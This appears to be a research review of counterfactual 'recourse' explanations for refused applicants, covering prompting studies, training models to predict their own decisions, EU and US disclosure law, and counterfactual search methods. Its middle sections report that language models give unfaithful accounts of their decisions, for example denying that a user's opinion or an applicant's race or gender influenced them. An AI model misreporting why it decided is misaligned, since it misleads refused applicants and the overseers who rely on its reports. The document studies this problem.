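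Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to name every rule behind the refusal raised recourse validity for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The gains ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 61 for Gemma-3-12B. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. But models also cited more irrelevant factors, so applicants might work on changes they don't need. With the added sentence, about a quarter of the factors Gemma-3-12B cited were not part of any reason for the refusal, compared with a tenth before.

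This remedy may not work for longer and less orderly cases. Zhao and colleagues also told their models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence, but the share of incomplete justifications fell by only one or two points from 40%. Their gpt-oss models improved by at most 4.5 points, while gpt-oss-20b gained 35 points in Arunkumar V's study. This may be because Arunkumar V's cases are short lists of facts with definite values, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models had to find the relevant facts in passages of text and link each one to the right rule.

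Four open models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of cases when they answered directly or with little reasoning, and in 89% to 99% when they reasoned at length first. The two models tested with both long reasoning and the request for every rule gave recourse in 97% and 98% of cases. On refusals with four or more reasons, these two scored 62% to 79% with reasoning alone and 84% to 90% with both. More effort helped some frontier models on these cases, but not all. Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while Haiku 4.5 rose only to 78%.

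The most effective remedy was to compute every reason for the refusal from the rules and list them in the prompt, so that the language model only had to put them into words. For food assistance, a line in the list might state that the applicant is a student at least half-time and has no student exemption, and that these facts are enough for the refusal. With this list, acting on the three small models' explanations reversed the refusal in 95% of cases on average.

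Supplying only the smallest sufficient change helped less, but part of the difference is an artifact, because the program that read the explanations sometimes missed a factor they mentioned.

Withholding the rules from the prompt had the opposite effect, lowering the share of cases in which Gemma-4-31B gave recourse from 97% to 58%. In public housing cases, the share fell from 100% to 15%.

The order of the rules can also affect recourse validity. In a separate experiment, Arunkumar V invented a list of rules for blocking an AI agent's actions. Any matching rule was enough to block an action, so the order couldn't affect the decision. But reversing the list raised recourse validity from 32% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku tended to name whichever matching rule came first. Telling it that the order had no meaning raised its recourse validity from 75%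 to 100%, though the same sentence didn't help Llama.

An agency that asks several models for an explanation may get the same reason from each. When Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B were told that the order of the reasons was meaningless, the reason each model chose most often was the same in 73% to 82% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. They tended to choose the most striking rules, such as one against sending data to unknown websites.

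### Following the advice exactly as written

A recourse-valid explanation can still contain bad advice. Suppose the housing agency tells a family that they have too many assets and own a suitable home, and advises them to spend some of their savings. The explanation cites both obstacles, so it counts as recourse-valid. But if the family follows the advice, the agency will refuse them again because they still own the home.

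Arunkumar V used a language model to extract the specific changes that each explanation proposed. A program then made exactly those changes to the record and re-ran the decision. When the prompt asked what would need to change, three small models proposed a definite change in 81% to 86% of explanations, but the change reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21%. Their recourse validity on the same explanations was 25% to 34%.

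With this prompt, failing the recourse test was a strong sign of bad advice. The proposed changes worked for at most 2% of explanations that failed the test and 59% to 64% of those that passed. A checker can therefore use the test to reject explanations, but still has to run the proposed change before promising an applicant that it will work.

Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, also wrote explanations directly to the applicant. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, while their recourse validity ranged from 37% to 95%. The prompt for these explanations asked why the agency had refused the request, not what to do next, so some explanations may have named the right factors without proposing a specific change. Nobody has checked by hand how accurately the language model picked out the changes, so the exact percentages for advice that worked as written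 are less certain than those for recourse validity.

### Simplified rules and invented cases

Every applicant in the study is an invented combination of facts, and nobody acted on an explanation and reapplied. The rules are also simplified. In the study's version of the public housing program, assets and home ownership can change independently, but in reality they may be connected. A worked example in HUD's notice counts a plot of land toward a family's net assets. A family's home might likewise put it over the asset limit, and then a single change could resolve both the ownership problem and the asset problem.

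The evidence is thinnest for people who have several obstacles but could still overcome them, and they are the ones who most need good advice. After Arunkumar V held fixed what applicants can't change, 13 of the 30 food assistance refusals remained, along with 13 of the 30 for student aid and 7 of the 30 for public housing. In these few cases, the frontier models gave usable recourse about 96% of the time for student aid and 98% for public housing, compared with 26% and 36% for the small models.

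For the other applicants, the correct explanation is that no change would help. The study didn't measure whether models produce this explanation, although a permanently ineligible person who is told to reduce her assets could lose a lot of money and still be refused.

We also don't know how people would respond to these explanations. Arunkumar V had six small language models play refused applicants and choose which facts to change. The models chose enough changes to overcome every obstacle in 1% to 4% of trials when they saw only one reason for the refusal, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when they saw every reason. People may read more carefully than the weakest of these models, but a person who hears only one reason can't know there are others.

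### Why models do worse on their own decisions

These results look much better than those for models that explain their own decisions. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues concluded that language models are still far from giving correct counterfactuals for their own predictions. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from reasoning when models looked for the smallest change that would change the decision.

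In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that only 25% of the 900 counterfactuals that six models wrote for clinical questions were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts, which implies a success rate of about 17% across the other five. In the most common failure, the model made a medically reasonable change that left the answer the same. The study also counted a counterfactual as invalid if it changed too much of the case, which accounted for 26% of the failures, so its validity rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

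Part of the difference is that when a decision is based on written rules, a model can find the reasons by going through the rules one at a time, and more reasoning gives it more time to do that. When the model itself makes the decision, it has no list of rules to check and has to predict its own answer.

Recourse validity is also an easier test to pass, because an explanation can be recourse-valid if it just names the right factors, while a counterfactual about a model's own decision has to specify a record that gets the other answer. A closer comparison is the test in which advice is followed exactly as written, and even models that were given the rules often failed it.

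The most effective remedy is also unavailable when a language model makes the decision, because nobody can compute all the reasons for the decision from a short set of rules. A bank might put its lending policy in the model's prompt and have a second model explain refusals from the same text. If the first model didn't follow the policy, the second could correctly list every obstacle in it, and an applicant could overcome them all and still be refused.

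## Training models to predict their own decisions

When a language model makes the decision itself, the explanation "with a salary of $100,000 I would have approved you" predicts the model's answer to an application it was not given. Unless someone re-runs the decision with that salary, the explanation is only as reliable as the model's predictions of its own decisions. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers, as the six-step prompt did, barely helped, so researchers have tried training models to do it.

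A model has to predict its own decisions very accurately to be useful for finding the smallest sufficient change. Suppose a model would approve an applicant at a salary of $125,000 or more. It considers $80,000, $85,000 and so on, and names the first salary it expects to approve. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it correctly predicts a refusal at all nine salaries below $125,000 is 0.9⁹, or 39%. In the other 61% of cases, it names a salary that is too low. Real mistakes probably cluster near $125,000, so the named salary might be only slightly too low, but an applicant who earned that amount would still be refused.

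Ordinary training does little to reward this accuracy. A model learns to predict text that people wrote, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Someone rating the statement about the $100,000 salary can judge whether it sounds sensible, but doesn't see how the model answers the same application with that salary, so a false statement earns the same reward as a true one if it is equally convincing.

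### Judging an explanation by the predictions it allows

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed testing explanations for counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether they help people predict the model's answers to changed inputs. The test compares the answer people expect after reading the explanation with the answer the model gives. In their example, GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly is not hard to find. Although the explanation is reasonable as a statement about Morocco, it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers related questions.

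They measure this with

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)]

where C is a set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the answer a reader infers from the explanation, and f(x′) is the model's real answer. Validity tests only the one altered record that a counterfactual proposes. Precision also applies to an explanation such as "your debt payments are above 40% of your income", which implies answers for many other applications.

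On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of 77% and GPT-4's 81% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because their plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

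### How much untrained models' explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied a similar test to 18 newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models decided cases from seven datasets and explained each decision. In one dataset they judged whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in another whether an employee is likely to leave the company soon. The rest cover three diseases, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

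For each case, the researchers chose a similar one from the same dataset, usually differing in only one or two factors. Five other language models then predicted what the first model would decide about it. They made one prediction knowing only the original decision and another after also reading the explanation. The study's measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

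gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of predictors' mistakes that the explanations eliminate. If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, and in 6% to 9% for the larger and proprietary models. On the income task, this was more common when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Education and occupation are the factors an applicant would be most likely to ask about.

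Inconsistent decisions explain only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B sometimes answers the same case differently, so even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer could have reached a gain of only 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%.

This study set a different task from the earlier one in which Mayne and colleagues found that models don't know their own decision boundaries, so the two results may not conflict, although they seem to. Both studies have the same lead author. In the earlier study, the model had to produce a record just across the boundary, with an exact age and level of education, for example. In the later one, another model had to guess the decision on a record it was given, and the researchers had grouped ages and other numbers into broad bands. An explanation such as "Her education was the main reason" could help the guessing model even if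 the explaining model didn't know which level of education would have changed its answer, which is what a refused applicant usually needs to know.

### Training on the measured effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular change would alter their answer, which is what an applicant would ask. They ran each model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and ran the edited versions to find the cause.

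In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values that were not a maximum and a minimum. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was at most 15 points. They left out edits with effects in between, which are the borderline cases where self-prediction is hardest.

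Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both did substantially better on new cases than before training. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's when it predicted their behaviour from the same conversations. Training therefore brought the small Qwen3-8B up to the level of a much stronger observer, but not clearly above it.

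The improvement carried over to a kind of test not in the training data. The researchers added a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion or a professor's supposed answer, and asked the model whether its answer would change without the cue. The table shows how often each model answered yes. A perfect predictor would answer yes in 100% of cases where the cue had changed the answer and 0% of cases where it hadn't.

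| Model answering | User's opinion mattered | User's opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

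After training, the larger model still denied that the user's opinion had influenced it in 89% of the cases where that opinion had changed its verdict. Its AUROC was better than these answers suggest, because the probability it gave to "yes" tended to be higher when the opinion had mattered, but was rarely high enough for it to answer yes. A lender with access to the probabilities could correct for this by lowering the threshold for a yes. An applicant who asked such a model in a chat whether a factor had mattered would usually be told that it hadn't.

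Training the models to write free-form explanations worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer, Qwen3.5-397B correctly included or omitted the cue as a reason in 68% of cases, up from 59%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It gave the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected its answer and in 82% of cases where it hadn't.

In the more varied cases from real conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones. The explanations named specific changes confidently and were often wrong, and a bad counterfactual harms an applicant for the same reason. Before training, the explanations hadn't helped at all. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* got better results because it used decisions on structured records, while they studied odd behaviour in open-ended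 conversations. Loan applications are more like the structured records.

### From planted cues to ordinary changes

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether training on one kind of change improves explanations of others, using the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and ran the model with and without them. Another language model read the reasoning and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewritten version.

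The method rewards a model for reporting that it followed the professor but doesn't reward it for ignoring the professor. A lender's model trained this way could learn to report that an applicant's postcode affected its decision and still use the postcode.

For gpt-oss-120b, the training raised a combined score for detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms by 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained and tested the model on more ordinary changes than planted cues, such as asking the same question about a different thing or reversing it from "most" to "least". Its predictions about these changes became only 2 points more accurate. A loan application contains many possible influences rather than one obvious cue, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the training would help with lending decisions.

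Training on cues that favor an answer also didn't improve the reasoning about cues that count against one. This could matter for refusals, where much of the relevant evidence is unfavorable to the applicant. A lender that trained its model to acknowledge favorable evidence would have to test separately whether the model also acknowledges unfavorable evidence.

### Reporting the weight of each factor

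Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, come closest to a decision that weighs several factors at once. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as between two condos or two loans. The options always differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The preferred option was the one with the higher total

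score = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and aᵢ is the option's value on it, adjusted to a common scale.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The weights were random, so a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess the answer.

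| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model already used, before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model already used, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second round of training used correct reports for half the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The last two rows cover new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, so the training also improved the models' reports about how they already made choices. For comparison, the best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

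A correlation of 0.74 still leaves room for harmful errors. Suppose the two-factor lender's model correctly puts the applicant $25,000 short of the required total, but reports that each dollar in the bank counts eight times instead of five. It will advise her to save another $3,125, when she needs $5,000. In practice, the model would also have to get the shortfall right, which the experiment didn't test because its characters only compared two options.

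Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training the models to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way. Either mechanism is enough for someone who only needs accurate weights, but a description learned together with the choices might become outdated when later training changes the choices.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

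A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Researchers usually test for this by training two models on the same data to predict how one of them behaves. If that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, it probably has some privileged access.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own answers much more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict them. They added a hint to exam questions and trained both models to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen was exactly right in 83% of cases and Llama in 58%. Without training, Qwen was right in only 9%.

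Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with the same two model families, using their varied prompt edits instead of a single hint, and found no advantage in either direction. They suggest that privileged access may appear only in some set-ups. Another possibility they raise is that both models must first learn how the target generally behaves, which takes longer with varied edits, so about 24,000 examples may have been too few for any privileged access to show.

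The results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* fall between these two. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision. The gain was 2 to 4 percentage points higher with the model's own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, it was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with the substitutes. Another model's explanation therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, and part of the remainder may come from the private reasoning that some of these models write before they answer.

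Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested for self-knowledge in a different way, by checking whether a model's explanations keep up with changes in its behaviour. Training a model to explain its behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the explanations it learned from gradually become outdated. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original answers and penalized it for changing those answers, but some changed anyway. Where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases on exam hints, 82% on moral judgements of people's conduct and 63% on refusals of requests. These percentages exclude explanations that matched neither.

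Without the penalty, the effect disappeared, and the model described its old behaviour better than its new one. The effect remained when the training explanations instead described Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, but the share of correct self-explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Swapping parts of the model's internal activity between two prompts also tended to change the answer and the explanation together, which suggests that both depend on some of the same computation.

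Guo and colleagues call this a different and potentially stronger version of privileged access. Their result doesn't settle the disagreement, because each of their models learned one narrow task with one known cue, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Of the experiments that trained two models to predict the effect of changed inputs, only the one by Karvonen and colleagues varied the kinds of changes, and it found no inside knowledge.

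For a lender, the dispute affects which model should write the explanations. If the deciding model has no useful privileged access, a separate model trained on the lender's re-runs could do equally well. The lender could then improve the explanations without changing the deciding model.

### Why not just run the changed case?

Anyone who can submit an altered record to a model can see whether its decision changes, so they don't need the model to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues agree that such predictions aren't useful in themselves, and treat them as practice for questions that nobody can check directly. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, people should always check a model's reports about itself by more rigorous means.

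For an ordinary loan application, there is little benefit in asking a model to predict whether a higher salary would change its decision. The prediction takes one prompt and may be wrong, while submitting the application with the higher salary also takes one prompt and shows what the model actually decides.

Forecasts could save money when each decision is expensive, for example if the model reasons at length, searches for documents or interviews the applicant. They could also help when there are too many combinations of factors to test. If the model could name the few factors that matter in one answer, the lender could re-run the decision with only the most promising combinations. The model would have to name the right factors, and the lender would still have to re-run the decision with the combination it finally chose.

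Sometimes nobody can run the model on the changed case. A lender may have retired the model, or a rejected candidate may be able to question an employer's chatbot but not submit another application. Some changes also don't specify a single altered record. If a model rejects someone after an interview, testing the claim "you would have been hired if you had answered more confidently" would require inventing a different interview.

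Reading a model's internal activity cannot yet replace re-running the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that translate internal activity into words or labelled features, and none improved its predictions of what an edit would do. When a re-run is impossible, the best available evidence is how often the same model's forecasts were right on similar cases that could be re-run. A lender has to collect that evidence before it retires the model.

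### What this means for hiring and credit

None of these training experiments used real lending or hiring decisions. The closest evidence comes from models without this training predicting income and employee turnover, and from trained models stating the weights behind choices between products. None of the studies trained a model on a lender's refusals and then measured whether its counterfactuals became valid or came closer to the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

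A lender could run that experiment. The re-runs it needs to check explanations would also provide the training data, since each one shows whether a change altered the decision. The lender should test the trained model on factors and applicants left out of training, and include changes close to the decision boundary, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded. In hiring, it would be important to test whether a trained model reports the influence of race and gender that Karvonen and Marks found, which never appeared in the models' reasoning.

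Training a model to explain its decisions can also change them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments that mixed in Llama's explanations, the trained model kept both its original answers, with and without the hint, on only about 80% of questions, despite the penalty for changing them. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep one model's general behaviour almost unchanged, though this didn't improve its predictions. A lender can avoid the problem by leaving the deciding model unchanged and training a copy to explain it, as Li and colleagues did.

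An organization that can't train its model can instead change the model's decisions to fit its explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. The model makes a decision and explains it. A second model then deletes every factor that the explanation didn't list, and the first model decides again using what is left. For example, if a model favors a female nurse because of her gender but lists only skills and age in its explanation, it has to choose again without information about either candidate's gender.

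On questions where a hint had changed the answer, this method raised the correlation between a factor's real influence and how often the explanation mentioned it from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. The method suits factors that should not affect the decision, provided the remaining details don't reveal them. It is less suitable for credit decisions, because if an explanation omitted an applicant's missed payments, the decision would no longer take them into account. It also doesn't show the applicant what salary would have been enough.

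## Preparing the explanation a refused person receives

Before sending a refused applicant a letter, the lender has to choose which counterfactual to include, decide what else she needs to know, and make sure the wording is still true. The legal minimum for the letter's content differs between the European Union and the United States.

### What EU law requires

In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to an Austrian court, the information it gave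 her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The ruling added that, for a credit profile like the one in this case, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

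Companies may therefore explain such a decision with a counterfactual, but they don't have to, and the counterfactual must also meet the ruling's other conditions. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and "with an income of $3,750 a month you would have been approved" doesn't reveal that the lender also looked at her credit history. A lender that relies on a counterfactual should probably list the data as well. A false counterfactual doesn't meet the conditions because it doesn't describe what the lender actually applied, so it is risky to send a model's untested account of its own decision.

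The main purpose of this right, according to the Court of Justice of the EU, is to let people contest the decision. Advice on what to change before reapplying does little for someone who thinks the refusal was wrong. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

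Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Unlike the GDPR right, it extends to decisions that an employee makes using the system's output. A counterfactual can convey a main element of the decision but not the system's role, so the lender has to state separately whether the system made the decision alone or informed an employee's decision.

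It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The article took effect with most of the Act on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, so the right formally applies before the classification it depends on does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the postponement alongside the Act's other dates.

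The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before the classification rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers every private credit or hiring system in use today. A court might read the dates differently, but the GDPR right applies either way.

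### What US law requires of lenders

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to say what would have changed the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. "You did not meet our internal standards" and "your score was too low" are not specific enough. The regulation covers only credit, so it does not entitle rejected job applicants to reasons.

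The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator in charge, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, but advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender has five independent reasons to refuse her and its letter lists only four, she can fix all four and still be refused. The number is only advice, however, and a lender must always disclose any factor that led to an automatic refusal, so it should list the fifth.

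A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence", so a lawful notice may contain no counterfactual, or even any indication of whether the factor was too high or too low.

A notice can also comply with the regulation and still lead the applicant away from the change that would work. The lender described earlier starts everyone at 10 points and refuses anyone below 8. A low income subtracts 2 points, a recent bankruptcy 3 and a short work history 1, while a high income adds 4. One method the CFPB accepts compares a refused applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants at or just above the pass mark. With complete information, the only way to score exactly 8 at this lender is to have a low income, no bankruptcy and a long enough work history. A refused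 woman with all three problems is 3 points behind those applicants on bankruptcy, 1 behind on work history and level on income.

Her notice would name the bankruptcy and the work history as the principal reasons. Removing either one alone would still leave her below 8 points, whereas a high income alone would have got her the loan, so she also needs the counterfactual about income. The lender couldn't send only that counterfactual, because the regulation doesn't allow it to leave out a principal reason.

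The CFPB's comment covers decisions made by scoring systems and by people, but doesn't mention language models. In both cases, the reasons a lender states must be factors it actually considered. A model's explanation of its own decision is weak evidence that the stated reasons meet this requirement, because such explanations often omit factors that affected the decision.

Recent changes haven't removed these duties. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation and its official comment remain. The latest amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, and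 none of them concerns refusal notices.

### From the refusal to the letter

A lender can prepare the explanation in five steps:

1. Identify the decision function that refused the applicant, and keep its exact version, prompt and settings.
2. Mark what she is asking for and what she cannot change.
3. Search for altered records that this decision function approves.
4. Have a language model, or a fixed template, put the result into words.
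5. Check the finished wording against the computed change.

When a decision has several stages, it is easy to explain the wrong one. Suppose a scoring model passes an applicant and an employee then refuses her. A counterfactual computed on the scoring model would explain a decision that went in her favor. Regulation B's official comment requires the reasons to come from the stage she failed.

In the second step, the lender should separate facts that nobody can change, such as a past bankruptcy, from facts that change only with time, such as the length of a credit history. If the lender marks credit history as fixed, the search may find no change that would help the applicant, even when waiting would.

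### How a search finds the change

The method that Wachter and colleagues proposed works on a scoring model that returns a number. It looks for the altered record x′ with the lowest value of

λ (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the altered record's score, t is the target score, d is the distance from the real record x, and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

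Consider again the applicant whose lender adds her $75,000 salary to five times her bank balance. At her present balance, she needs a salary of $100,000. Suppose salaries typically vary by $10,000. With the salary s in thousands of dollars, the search minimises

λ (100 − s)² + (s − 75)/10

which for large enough λ is lowest at s = 100 − 1/(20λ). For λ = 0.01 the answer is $95,000, for λ = 0.1 it is $99,500, and for λ = 1 it is $99,950. The answer gets ever closer to $100,000 but always falls short. A lender that stopped at "close enough" would quote a salary at which it still refuses her. It should aim slightly above the pass mark, then re-run the decision on the exact figure that will appear in the letter.

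This search returns one counterfactual. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) describes DiCE, a software library that instead searches for several at once and rewards differences between them. For two counterfactuals at distance D, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. Without such a reward, an applicant's two options might be debt payments of $1,200 and $1,199 instead of, for example, lower payments and a higher income. The user can also specify which factors DiCE must leave unchanged.

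Some altered records are impossible for a real person to reach. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, trained a neural network to turn a refused record into one that gets the other decision. During training, the network incurs a penalty for each of the following:

- moving far from the original record
- changing many factors
- breaking rules that an expert has written
- breaking dependencies between factors that a program has found in the data
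- producing a record unlike any others

The last penalty uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much larger one means the record is isolated. Isolation matters because a scoring model's outputs may be erratic where it had few training examples.

One of the expert rules excludes advice to become younger. Another requires anyone who gains education to get older too, but it doesn't set a minimum number of years, so a high school graduate could satisfy it by getting a doctorate and ageing one year. Penalties during training discourage violations but don't prevent them, so a lender using such a method should still test every output against its rules and discard those that break them.

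### Searching when a language model decides

A language model that answers only "approve" or "refuse" gives no score for an optimiser to improve, so the lender has to try records and see which ones the model approves. The number of possible records grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with six possible values each make 6⁵ = 7,776 records, and running each record three times takes 23,328 calls. If a call cost one cent and took two seconds, the full search would cost about $233 and take about 13 hours with calls sent one at a time.

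| Search | Records | Calls at three runs each | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 7,776 | 23,328 | Nothing among the listed values |
| At most two factors changed | 276 | 828 | Any approval that needs three or more changes |
| Three values per factor | 243 | 729 | Precision, and approvals that occur only at skipped values |
| One factor changed | 26 | 78 | Any approval that needs a combination |

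If the five factors are everything the model sees, the 7,776 records include every possible applicant, so the lender can run the full search once and look up each refusal afterwards. The search limited to two changes takes 828 calls per person, so the full search takes fewer calls in total once at least 29 applicants have been refused. But the lender has to repeat the full search whenever the model or prompt changes. A real application with exact amounts and free text has too many possible versions to search them all.

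A coarser search can overstate the change an applicant needs to make. Suppose the lender's six income values run from $3,000 to $4,250 a month in steps of $250, and an applicant needs $3,750. If the lender tests only $3,000, $3,500 and $4,250, it will tell her she needs $4,250, which is $500 a month too high. Provided that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, the minimum must be above the highest income that failed and no higher than the lowest that succeeded. The lender can then find it by testing at most two more records.

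Starting from the best possible record and restoring the applicant's real values one at a time would take only six records, or 18 calls, but this shortcut works only if improving a value never makes the model's decision worse for the applicant.

When a model's decisions vary between runs, a search for the closest approved record tends to pick one that was approved by chance. Suppose the model approves a record only 10% of the time, and the search accepts a record if at least two of three runs approve it. The chance that the search accepts this record is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If 100 such records lie between the applicant and the decision boundary, there is a 94% chance that the search will accept at least one. It would then return that record as the smallest sufficient change, and an applicant who made the change would probably be refused again.

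After choosing a record, the lender therefore needs to test it with new runs. For example, a lender with a fixed budget of 300 calls could run each of the 275 single and double changes once and use the other 25 calls to test the best candidate. If the model approves that record all 25 times, the lender can be 95% confident that the model would approve it at least 89% of the time. Otherwise, the lender has no calls left to test the next candidate. Running each record only once will also miss some good options, including one in ten of those that the model approves 90% of the time.

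### Which explanations people understand

The evidence doesn't clearly favor counterfactuals over other explanations. In a review of earlier experiments, VanNostrand and colleagues cite one on predicting reoffending in which counterfactuals and lists of important factors improved people's understanding by similar amounts. In a loan scenario, people understood the system better after seeing several counterfactuals than after seeing one. Two other studies found that people judged decisions fairest when given both counterfactuals and important factors. These findings support giving an applicant the reasons for the refusal and more than one way to qualify.

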